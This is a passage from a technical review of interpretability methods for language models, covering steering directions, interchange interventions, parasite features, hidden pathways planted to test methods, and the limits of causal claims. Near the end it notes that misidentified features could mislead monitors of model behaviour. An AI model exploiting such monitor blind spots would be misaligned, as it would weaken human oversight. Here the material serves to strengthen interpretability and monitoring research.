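If later layers have learned to use a direction, they should respond differently to a change along it than to an equally large change in a random direction. In *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2* (2024), Stefan Heimersheim rotated natural activations towards other vectors while keeping their length constant. GPT-2's output hardly changed until the angle reached about 40 degrees for a random target, and it changed sooner when the target was another natural activation. He later became less confident in this difference because *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) introduced a better random baseline. Lee and Heimersheim also found that SAE directions had larger effects if the SAE used fewer features at a time. By contrast, *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024)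 reports that the model was more sensitive to changes towards activations built from SAE features than to changes towards random ones.

In later preliminary experiments with Gemma, Llama and Qwen models, contrastive directions, which are differences of means between matched texts, affected a late layer at much smaller angles than random directions did. SAE directions mostly resembled random ones.

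Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, used a different comparison. They asked whether a model responds more to a direction than to mixtures of it with another. For two directions, let x and y be the sizes of the change along each, divided by the size at which that direction alone produces a fixed response. They fitted the combinations that produce the same response with

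xᵖ + yᵖ = 1

If p is 2, a mixture is as effective as either direction alone. If p is larger, the mixture must be larger to have the same effect. For an equal mixture of two equally sensitive directions, the necessary size is 2^(1/2 − 1/p) times that of a single direction. The results for Gemma-2-9B were as follows, with the last column calculated from this formula:

| Directions | Mean p | Extra size needed for a mixture |
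|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.42 | 6% |
| Most active SAE features | 2.28 | 4% |
| Optimised for a large effect on later layers | 2.21 | 3% |
| Differences between random texts | 2.05 | 1% |
| Random | 2.03 | Less than 1% |

The contrastive result held in all six models tested, and p fell towards 2 as the directions were rotated towards random ones. This is good evidence that the network responds differently to these directions than to their mixtures, although the difference is small. The result is compatible with the weak response to SAE directions because the calculation first divides by each direction's sensitivity, so an SAE direction may need as large a change as a random one and still be more effective than its mixtures.

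The network may be correcting errors along directions it uses, but Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also consider broad basins, like those Finlayson and colleagues mapped, as an explanation. In preliminary work, they searched for directions with a high p and found some that did not otherwise behave like features. Neither p nor the additivity residual of Ma and colleagues depends on the labels.

### Detecting the wrong route

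One precaution is to keep interventions close to natural activations. If the activations for the days of the week lie on a curve, the straight line between two days leaves the curve. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) instead steered along a fitted curved surface, on questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. The outputs resembled natural ones more closely than those from straight-line steering. Grant and colleagues added a penalty to distributed alignment search for distance from natural activations with the intended values. In a Llama-based model, this reduced the method's divergence without lowering its accuracy.

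But closeness to natural activations is a poor test of whether an intervention works through the mechanism the model normally uses. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four language models. The pathways were inactive on all test prompts without an intervention, and switching them off showed which interventions depended on them. One task was to choose "he" or "she" after a sentence about a man or a woman. Among successful interventions on this task, two common measures of distance from natural activations identified those that needed a planted pathway with an AUROC of only 0.21 to 0.46, worse than chance. Those interventions tended to be closer to natural activations than the other successful ones, possibly because a small change was enough to trigger a pathway.

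A better method restricts each later neuron to its range on natural inputs with the same output, then measures how much of the effect disappears. In the small network above, u₃ is always 0 on such inputs, so the method would switch it off and the first B would remain B. The method's AUROC was 0.82 to 1.00 for pathways that pushed individual neurons out of range. In the three larger models, it fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 for pathways in which every neuron stayed within its range and only their combination was unusual. Projecting the later activations onto nearby natural ones often helped with these pathways, but not for the pronoun task in Qwen2.5-7B.

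In models without planted pathways, at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions relied heavily on out-of-range neurons. This suggests that such false successes are rare in simple grammatical tasks. This result is much weaker evidence about unusual combinations, because the check caught at most 2.6% of the planted cases of that type. The vectors in these experiments were also at most five times the mean difference between the two kinds of prompt, so the low rate may not apply to function vectors at 77 times the natural change.

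Methods trained to make interventions succeed call for more caution. When Liu and Chen trained distributed alignment search on models with planted out-of-range pathways, between 81% and 100% of its successes on the pronoun task depended on those pathways. In unmodified Qwen2.5-7B, they barred the method from using the main direction found by ordinary training and the leading directions of natural variation. About 30% of its remaining successes on verb agreement relied heavily on out-of-range neurons.

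### When an unnatural activation is still informative

An unnatural activation can still reveal a real mechanism. In the hidden-phase experiment, the printed token showed one phase while the activation contained the other. No prompt produces this combination, yet the model applied the next move correctly. The contradiction was necessary because otherwise the printed token could have explained the result. Researchers can separate two variables that always occur together only by creating combinations that natural inputs lack.

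*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026), a study of alignment maps that join unrelated directions, cites an earlier reply of this kind: using directions that the model otherwise ignores does not in itself make an intervention faulty. This is persuasive for harmless divergence and for claims about control, but less so when someone infers the model's normal mechanism from a successful intervention that depends on a unit like u₃.

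For a direction labelled "past tense", the equivalent of the move-swap control would vary the next verb. If the model uses the changed value as tense, the same intervention should turn "is" into "was", "can" into "could" and "sing" into "sang". A vector that only favours the word "was" would fail on the other verbs.

The steering vector's strength should match the difference in activations between real present- and past-tense sentences, at a layer where transplanting that natural difference also changes the verb. If the transplant works but the steering vector has to be many times larger, the vector probably changes the verb in a different way. If neither works at natural size, this may be the wrong layer for the comparison.

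Researchers can then restrict the later neurons to their ranges on real past-tense sentences. They can also remove the attention connections the model needs to choose the tense of ordinary sentences. If steering still produces "was" without those connections, it must be working through another route. Researchers would then have to check whether the model also uses that route on ordinary sentences before treating it as part of the model's normal handling of tense.

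## What passing the tests establishes

A feature can pass tests of effectiveness, composability and reversibility even if its label is wrong. The best-studied examples involve interchange interventions, which swap activations between inputs. Researchers often take a successful swap as evidence that a network computes with a variable. In these examples, the swap succeeds because it links a difference between inputs to a way of changing the output, although the network itself does not link the two.

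### The interpretability illusion

In 2024, Makelov, Lange and colleagues described such a case and called it an interpretability illusion. In Sutter, Yao and colleagues' summary, the illusion involves two perpendicular directions. Activity along the first, the disconnected direction, differs between inputs but doesn't affect the output. Activity along the second, the dormant direction, doesn't differ between inputs but would change the output if something activated it. A swap along a direction between the two takes its information from the disconnected direction and changes the output through the dormant one.

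A small network shows how this works. Suppose that x is 1 for a past-tense sentence and −1 for a present-tense sentence, and that

h = (x, 0, x)

y = 2h₂ + h₃

The network outputs "was" if y is positive and "is" if y is negative. Since h₂ is always 0, the network gets the tense from h₃ alone, and h₁ has no effect. The direction v = (0.71, 0.71, 0) has no h₃ component. Copying the value along v from a past-tense sentence into a present-tense one changes (−1, 0, −1) to (0, 1, −1), so y = 1 and the network outputs "was".

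This swap passes the other tests too. The opposite swap turns "was" into "is", and swapping the original value back in restores the original activation. Because y is a weighted sum, the effect of v also adds to the effect of any other direction. Ablating v seems to confirm the label as well, but only because it changes h₂, which is 0 in every ordinary run. Projecting v out of the past-tense activation (1, 0, 1) gives (0.5, −0.5, 1), so y falls from 1 to 0 and the output no longer favors either verb. Setting both h₁ and h₂ to 0 leaves y at 1. A test of necessity should therefore remove the whole plane that contains both parts of v, since removing only v produces the same illusion as the swap.

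Makelov and colleagues considered such swaps unfaithful because they depend on the null space, the set of directions that later computation ignores. Wu, Geiger and colleagues replied in the same year that a genuine representation need not be perpendicular to the null space. For example, an earlier layer might write x into both entries of h, giving h = (x, x), while the output depends only on h₂. The network then stores x along the direction (0.71, 0.71), and a swap along this direction is legitimate even though half of the direction's squared length lies in the ignored entry h₁.

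The reply is right that a component in the null space proves nothing, but this does not justify the label in the small network, because h₂ carries no information about tense there in an ordinary run, as it does in the legitimate case. Liu and Chen's check, which restricts later neurons to their natural range, should therefore distinguish the two cases if applied to h₂.

### Any network and any algorithm

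The illusion requires a particular arrangement of directions, but a flexible enough alignment map can succeed without one. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, examined causal abstraction, the framework behind distributed alignment search. Under this framework, a network implements an algorithm if interventions on the network have the same results as the corresponding interventions on the algorithm's variables. The framework allows any invertible alignment map, although most studies use linear ones. Sutter, Minder and colleagues proved that without such a restriction, one can match any network to any algorithm for the task, given five assumptions:

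- The number of possible inputs is countable, as it is for texts.
- No layer loses information, so different inputs always produce different activations.
- In every layer, each output has at least one activation that leads to it.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's steps.
- The network solves the task.

These assumptions are mild for language models. Sutter, Minder and colleagues show that, ignoring rounding, the second assumption almost surely holds for a transformer with random weights. The third may fail in theory, but in practice language models seem able to produce all their outputs.

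Under these assumptions, the map can work like a lookup table. Each activation corresponds to only one input, so the map can assign to it whatever values the algorithm's variables would have on that input. After a swap, the map can send the new combination of values to an activation that leads to the algorithm's answer. The algorithm is then encoded entirely in the map. Sofia judged Omar's experiments by a similar rule, since here too a change counts as setting a variable if it gives the right result.

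The theorem guarantees only that such a map exists, not that anyone could learn it from limited data. Sutter, Minder and colleagues therefore trained non-linear maps and measured, on held-out examples, how often the network's answer after a swap agreed with the algorithm's. In one task, a small network received two pairs of vectors and had to answer yes if the vectors were equal in both pairs or in neither. With linear maps, agreement with an algorithm that first compares the vectors within each pair fell substantially in the third layer, which suggests that the comparisons are harder to find there. The drop disappeared with non-linear maps, which also reached over 80% agreement in networks with random weights.

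They repeated the experiment with Pythia language models of 31 to 410 million parameters. The models read, for example, that Juana and Kristi found a mango and that Kristi gave it to someone, and had to continue with "Juana". The algorithm has a single variable, which records the order in which the names appear. Only the two larger models learned the task, but the trained maps matched the algorithm perfectly to untrained models of every size, even though these models don't satisfy the theorem's fifth assumption. The maps failed to match some algorithms. In the task with vectors, an algorithm that copies the first vector stayed near 50% with every map, probably because the maps were too small.

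Testing on held-out data did not expose these matches, but comparison with an untrained network does. In the largest Pythia model, an eight-layer map was nearly perfect throughout training, whereas linear maps approached a perfect match only at the end. A linear map's success is therefore better evidence about the trained model. But some variables may be stored non-linearly, and a linear map would miss them. Sutter, Minder and colleagues see no principled way to decide how complex a map to allow, and they call this the non-linear representation dilemma.

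The theorem is a weaker objection to directions from a difference of means or an SAE, because these are not trained to make an interchange succeed and so have less opportunity to fit the hypothesis. Their labels can still be wrong, as the small network with the dormant entry shows.

### Parasite features

Restricting alignment maps to linear functions does not fully solve the problem. Sutter, Yao and colleagues found that linear maps can connect a direction that separates inputs with an unrelated direction that steers the output. They call the result a parasite feature. The network can ordinarily use both directions, though for different purposes, whereas the illusion involves a dormant direction.

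Their thought experiment concerns a model of English that makes verbs agree with their subjects. One of its neurons records whether the subject is a man or a woman, but nothing in the model depends on this neuron. Activations have the form (gender, number), where gender is −1 for a man and 1 for a woman, and the verb is singular if number is negative. "The man next to the counter" gives (−1, −1) and "The woman next to the counter" gives (1, −1), so the model continues both with "is".

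A linear alignment map may read along one vector, r, and write along another, w. With h for the base activation and g for the source, the swap is

h′ = h + (r·g − r·h)w, where r·w = 1

Let r = (1, 0) and w = (1, 1). Copying the feature from the sentence about the woman into the sentence about the man gives (−1, −1) + 2(1, 1) = (1, 1). Number is now positive, so the model writes "are". We would expect the same result if the subject's gender determined the verb's number.

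A rotation has less freedom than a general linear map because it must read and write along the same vector. If that vector is (0.71, 0.71), the same swap gives (0, 0), which is on the boundary between singular and plural. A rotation can't stretch the difference between the two sentences to cross that boundary, as a general linear map can.

Sutter, Yao and colleagues proved that a linear map with this behaviour exists under three conditions. The first, steerability, requires a direction that controls the output, so that the model behaves one way when the reading along it is above a threshold and the other way when the reading is below the negative of that threshold. The second, discrimination, requires a direction along which the two groups of inputs lie on opposite sides of a gap. The third, sufficient separation, requires the groups to be far apart compared with the variation within each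 group, because the same stretch factor must make a swap between groups push the output over the threshold and a swap within a group leave it where it was.

For perpendicular directions, the stretch factor λ must satisfy

(largest steering reading + threshold) / (gap between groups) < λ < (margin to threshold) / (spread within groups)

Suppose the gap is 1.9 and the spread within each group is 0.1. Readings along the steering direction have sizes between 0.8 and 1, and the threshold is 0.2, so the smallest margin is 0.6. Any λ between 0.63 and 6 then works. Because this range is so wide, many pairs of unrelated directions probably qualify. A similar theorem holds for rotations under stricter conditions. A rotation cannot stretch anything, so the groups must already be further apart than the distance to cover.

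### Gender, verbs and the carried one

Sutter, Yao and colleagues used maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. Each map rotates the whole activation, then applies an invertible linear function to two of the new coordinates. The intervention swaps one of these two coordinates. They trained the maps on 400 pairs of sentences to make the subject's gender control the verb's number in Pythia-1B. They expected a competent model not to work this way, and all the subjects were singular.

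The maps nevertheless had strong effects on new sentences in many layers, stronger than those of rotations. In the best layer of Qwen2-1.5B, the swap multiplied the odds of the target verb form by about 17, compared with about 8 for the best rotation. In GPT-2-medium, both methods multiplied the odds by about 12 at best. Rotations may therefore have found parasite features in that model, but Sutter, Yao and colleagues leave the question open.

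Nobody would propose that English verbs agree with gender, so this parasite feature is harmless. The carried one in two-digit addition is a more serious case because a model could plausibly represent it, and Mueller and colleagues had included it in their benchmark. Llama-3.1-8B solves 99.1% of such additions. Rotations do not locate the carry in this model, but the more flexible map does. Replacing the carry for 27 + 64 with the value from 18 + 11, which has no carry, makes the model answer 81 instead of 91.

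Sutter, Yao and colleagues then removed the two-dimensional plane that the map had found in layer 20, and accuracy was still 98.8%. Removing random planes left it at 99.12% on average, with a variation of 0.13 points. Removing this plane may have done slightly more harm than removing a random one, but if the model needed it to carry the one, most sums with a carry should have come out wrong. The researchers acknowledge that language models can compensate for missing parts, so the small drop alone does not prove that the plane is unused.

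A second experiment removes much of this doubt. The researchers trained the same kind of map, at the same layer, to make the carry change the answer by other amounts. It reached at least 96.6% accuracy for every number from 1 to 9. If the amount is 3, a missing carry would lower 91 to 88. No sensible addition algorithm has such a step. If the map can connect the carry with any change, its success with a change of 10 is weak evidence that the model itself connects the carry with 10. The model may still represent the carry elsewhere, perhaps non-linearly.

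In a third task, Llama read sentences such as "The concert was impressive and rewarding" and judged their sentiment. A map trained on other words made the sentence's topic (entertainment or food) control whether "positive" or "negative" was the more likely answer. On average, swaps between topics made the target answer 37 times more likely relative to the other answer. Swaps between two sentences on the same topic also affected the sentiment judgment. These swaps were not a neutral check, because training had rewarded the map for making the shared sentiment label more likely.

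### The diagnostic plot

Sutter, Yao and colleagues plotted the map's two coordinates as a plane to see the difference between a parasite and a genuine feature. For each point in the plane, they took a random prompt, moved its activation to that point, and coloured the point by the change in the output.

In both parasitic cases, the axis on which the inputs differed was perpendicular to the axis that steered the output. The unchanged prompts formed two groups along one diagonal, for example sums with and without a carry, and both groups lay in a region where interventions hardly changed the output. The output changed along the other diagonal, towards plural verbs on one side and singular verbs on the other, or towards answers higher or lower by 10.

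In the same plot for ordinary number agreement, where "the key" takes "is" and "the keys" takes "are", the activations for each group of prompts lay inside the region where the model outputs the matching verb. Moving an activation from the singular group to the plural group also changed the output from "is" to "are", so a single direction could both separate the inputs and steer the output.

The plots suggest a test, although this is an inference and not a reported experiment. Instead of swapping one coordinate, one could copy both from the source, which places the activation among those of the source's group. The output should change if the feature is genuine, but stay the same if it is a parasite feature, because both groups then lie in the region of no change. In the example with the man and the woman, copying both numbers gives (1, −1), and the verb remains singular.

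### Which tests would expose the error

The table compares the tests for the three main cases. "Calculation" refers to the small network, "experiment" to the results of Sutter, Yao and colleagues, and "inference" to what their set-up implies but they did not test directly.

| Test | Illusion in the small network | Gender and verb number | Carried one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | Passes (calculation) | Passes (experiment) | Passes (experiment) |
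| Reversibility | Passes (calculation) | Probably passes (inference) | Probably passes (inference) |
| Composability | Passes (calculation) | Hard to predict | Probably passes (inference) |
| Selectivity | No other output to test | Depends on the outputs tested (inference) | Passes for the ones digit (experiment) |
| Ablation of the whole plane | Fails (calculation) | Not applicable | Fails (experiment) |

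Reversibility offers little protection, because swapping the original value back in at the same layer always restores the activation. The sign test is no better if the training data contained swaps in both directions. Composability also offers little protection for the carried one. The parasite feature adds or subtracts 10, so its effect should combine with a change to one of the tens digits as a real carry's would.

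Selectivity depends on what one measures. In the addition task, only the exact answer counted as a success, so a successful swap left the ones digit intact. For gender, one could check whether the swap also changes a later "he" to "she", as a change to the subject's gender should. That would depend on whether the model reads the subject's gender from the direction that the map changes.

Ablating the whole plane is the only test in the table that exposes the carried one. It cannot expose the gender feature, because the model never made verbs agree with gender and so has no performance to lose. It is no use with untrained networks for the same reason. In these cases, a control on the labels works better. If the same method also finds a feature for a rule that the model cannot be following, or in a network that cannot do the task, then finding one for a plausible rule is weak evidence that the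 model follows that rule. Researchers who report a learned feature should therefore also report how well their method does with an absurd label.

### What a successful intervention supports

Even if a label survives all these controls, the evidence supports only certain claims. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper on how far interpretability claims generalise, sort such claims by Pearl's causal ladder. Its three rungs are association, intervention and counterfactual, and evidence from one rung does not support claims on a higher one. Their example is refusal:

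| Evidence | Supported claim | Unsupported claim |
|---|---|---|
| Activations differ between refusals and compliance | One can predict refusal from this layer | This layer computes refusal |
| Changing activations changes refusal | The change works under the tested conditions | This is *the* refusal mechanism, or it works against new jailbreaks |
| On one particular prompt, a different activation would have led to refusal | The change would have worked on that prompt | The same change works on other prompts |

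A successful steering experiment belongs in the middle row. It shows that the direction can control the behaviour in this model, with these prompts and at these strengths. It does not establish that the behaviour depends on the direction, because other pathways may produce the behaviour without it. It also does not establish that the direction is unique, since Braun and colleagues found different vectors that were equally effective.

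Joshi and colleagues treat necessity as the claim that the output for a particular input would have been different without the feature. They place this claim on the highest rung of the causal ladder because it requires a causal model that specifies what stays the same. This seems too strict for claims about a specific change to activations. A patient cannot both take and not take a drug, but a researcher can run the same prompt with and without an ablation and keep everything else fixed, so the network itself is the causal model. The difficulty remains for claims that use the feature's label, such as "the model would have complied if it had not considered the request harmful". Many changes to the activations might correspond to this condition, and they may have different results. Joshi and colleagues list when activation patching gives a valid counterfactual answer as an open problem.

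To support the stronger claim that a model represents a concept, Joshi and colleagues ask for evidence that a steering vector still works on different kinds of input, that its effect is selective, and ideally that interventions on it combine properly with the model's other computations. Selectivity and composability therefore help show whether the direction acts as a variable in the model, beyond confirming that it is effective. Transfer needs a separate test, because a vector can be selective, composable and reversible on one collection of prompts and fail on another. Joshi and colleagues cite studies in which edits to a model's knowledge did not carry over to paraphrased questions and steering vectors became miscalibrated on unfamiliar inputs.

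### Equivalence classes

Joshi and colleagues describe the limits of evidence using an equivalence class, a set of hypotheses that the available evidence cannot distinguish. A quantity is identifiable if it has the same value for every hypothesis in the class. More evidence shrinks the class, and a claim is justified if it holds for every remaining hypothesis.

Rotation is the simplest example. Suppose that a plane in the activations contains information about tense and formality, and that someone describes it by the axes a = (1, 0), labelled "past tense", and b = (0, 1), labelled "formal". Someone else rotates the axes by 45 degrees and uses

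c = (0.71, 0.71)

d = (−0.71, 0.71)

The activation (3, 1) has coordinates 3 and 1 on the original axes and 2.83 and −1.41 on the rotated ones, and either pair reproduces it exactly. A linear probe with access to the whole plane works equally well with either set of axes, and ablating the plane has the same effect in both. This evidence identifies the plane but not its axes, so it justifies labeling the plane "tense and formality" but not labeling a "past tense".

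Steering along single axes can distinguish the two descriptions, but only if one also measures properties other than the target. Adding c makes the text more past-tense, so c passes an effectiveness test for "past tense". The error in that label shows up only when a selectivity test finds that the text has also become more formal.

The sparsity penalty of an SAE also favours some axes over others. For the activation (3, 1), the absolute readings sum to 4 on the original axes, a and b, and to 4.24 on the rotated axes, c and d, so the penalty favours a and b. For (1, 1), the sums are 2 and 1.41, so it favours c and d. If past tense and formality mostly occur together in the training text, a sparse solution may therefore combine them in one feature. As Joshi and colleagues point out, a low training loss does not show that an SAE has recovered the right concepts, because many dictionaries can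 reach a similar loss.

Identifiability theorems give conditions under which the data determine a unique set of features. The sparse shift autoencoder, for example, learns from pairs of texts that differ in several concepts at once. If the concepts vary enough across pairs, it provably recovers each one, up to their order and scale. If sentiment and topic always change together, it can recover only a mixture of the two. Even a unique solution describes only the representation, so interventions are still needed to test whether the model computes with it.

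Composability can also help narrow the class. Reconstruction cannot distinguish SAE features from the rotated mixtures that Ma and colleagues tested, but the joint effects of interventions were closer to additive for the SAE features than for the mixtures. This favours the SAE's axes over random ones, although it does not show that they are the best axes or that their labels are correct.

How small the class has to be depends on the purpose. Joshi and colleagues suggest that steering may require only the right subspace, while editing a single piece of knowledge requires the individual coordinates.

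### A survey of claims in the literature

Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims from 50 papers on model internals, published between 2021 and 2026, to find out how often researchers claim more than their methods support. They had a language model, Claude Opus 4.5, assign each claim's method, and then its wording, to a rung of Pearl's ladder. A claim has a gap if its wording is on a higher rung than its method. For example, "the model encodes sentiment" has a gap of two rungs if it is based only on a probe, and "this is the circuit" has a gap of one if it is based on activation patching.

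Of the 185 scored claims, 53.5% had a gap (confidence interval 44% to 63%). The gap was one rung for 76 claims and two rungs for 23. The rate was almost the same in abstracts (53.3%) as elsewhere (52.9%), so lack of space doesn't seem to be the reason. Gaps were most common in papers on finding circuits, where on average 64% of a paper's claims had one, and least common in applied work, at 35%.

These figures reflect how papers word their claims more than how often the claims are wrong. The coding rules placed words such as "encodes", "represents" and "controls" on the highest rung, but many researchers use "encodes" to mean only that a probe can recover something. The rules treated hedged claims as unhedged. When Joshi and colleagues removed 12 gaps that depended only on conventional wording, the rate fell to 47.0%. They also had seven language models classify all the claims, and the models'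 agreement on wording was moderate (0.56, where 1 is perfect). A check of 43 claims against the original papers led to corrections to 16% of them, mostly to the recorded location of the claim in the paper.

Joshi and colleagues state that the survey should not count as evidence against the surveyed papers' findings. One paper's claim to have fully reverse-engineered an algorithm went beyond what its method could establish, but several groups have since replicated its results. The survey does show that readers cannot tell from a word like "represents" which tests a feature has passed.

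### Control without explanation

One response is that the stronger claims are unnecessary. Joshi and colleagues attribute this position to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025). That paper recommends choosing measurable tasks on which success would bring researchers closer to an ultimate goal, and judging methods by their results on these tasks. A developer who wants shorter answers can use any direction that reliably shortens them, even if ten others would work as well or the model doesn't normally use that one.

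Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a substitute task matters only if it carries over to the real goal. The evidence must therefore rule out explanations in which the method works on the substitute but fails on the goal, which is again a question of identifiability. Their example is probes trained on SAE features, which failed when the kind of text changed. In their view, the training data had not determined which features should generalise.

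The reply does not show that developers need to identify a feature before using it. They can also test the feature on a wide range of realistic inputs. Joshi and colleagues accept that such testing partly addresses the problem. They add that a causal analysis could indicate which changes to the input are likely to cause failure, but they have not yet shown that it predicts such failures.

Parasite features suggest that the pragmatic view is sufficient for steering a model, but not for disabling or monitoring a behaviour. The map for the carried one reliably changes Llama's answers by 10, and its label does not matter for that purpose. Disabling a behaviour requires evidence that the feature is necessary for it. Removing the plane hardly affects addition, so it would not stop the model from carrying. Monitoring requires evidence that the model uses what the monitor reads. The plane shows whether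 a sum has a carry but apparently not what the model does with it, so it could mislead someone monitoring how the model adds.

### Meaning as invariance

A different approach is to specify which changes of description should leave an interpretation valid. Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) argue in *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries* that existing definitions of interpretability are too informal to test. They propose four symmetries (transformations that preserve structure) and call a model interpretable for a person if it satisfies all four.

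The central symmetry is inference equivariance. A person can translate the model's input into their own concepts and predict the answer from those, or let the model answer and then translate its answer. Both routes must give the same result. Checking this for every input is impossible in practice, since there are about 10³⁰ possible black-and-white images of even 10 by 10 pixels. The second symmetry, information invariance, therefore requires a compressed description that keeps everything relevant to the answer. The third, concept-closure invariance, requires translations to preserve meaning. For example, "black" can be translated into French as "noir", because both words apply to the same objects, but not as "un".

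The last symmetry, structural invariance, requires the model to have a form that the person can reason about. Barbiero and colleagues give the example of a model whose answer is probably 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. This model is interpretable to a researcher who can also think in piecewise-linear functions, but not to a student who thinks only in weighted sums and so cannot reproduce it.

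On this view, if two descriptions of a plane lead to the same behaviour and differ only by a rotation, then a label that changes with the rotation reflects the researcher's choice of axes, and only the label of the plane describes the model. Joshi and colleagues consider the approach complementary to their own but have two reservations. It does not specify which practical failures follow when a method violates a symmetry. It also favours symmetries that suit human concepts, so researchers may overlook structure that affects the model's behaviour but matches no human concept.

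Barbiero and colleagues anticipate the objection that four symmetries may not be enough, and answer that one can add or refine symmetries as new requirements emerge. Parasite features suggest that at least inference equivariance needs such an addition. Inference equivariance would expose the gender feature without any intervention, because the rule "women take plural verbs" predicts "are" after "The woman next to the counter" and the model writes "is". But it would miss the carry feature, because a person who adds by carrying gets the same sums as Llama on nearly every problem, however Llama computes them. Only an intervention such as the ablation can reveal that the plane labelled "carry" has little to do with that computation.
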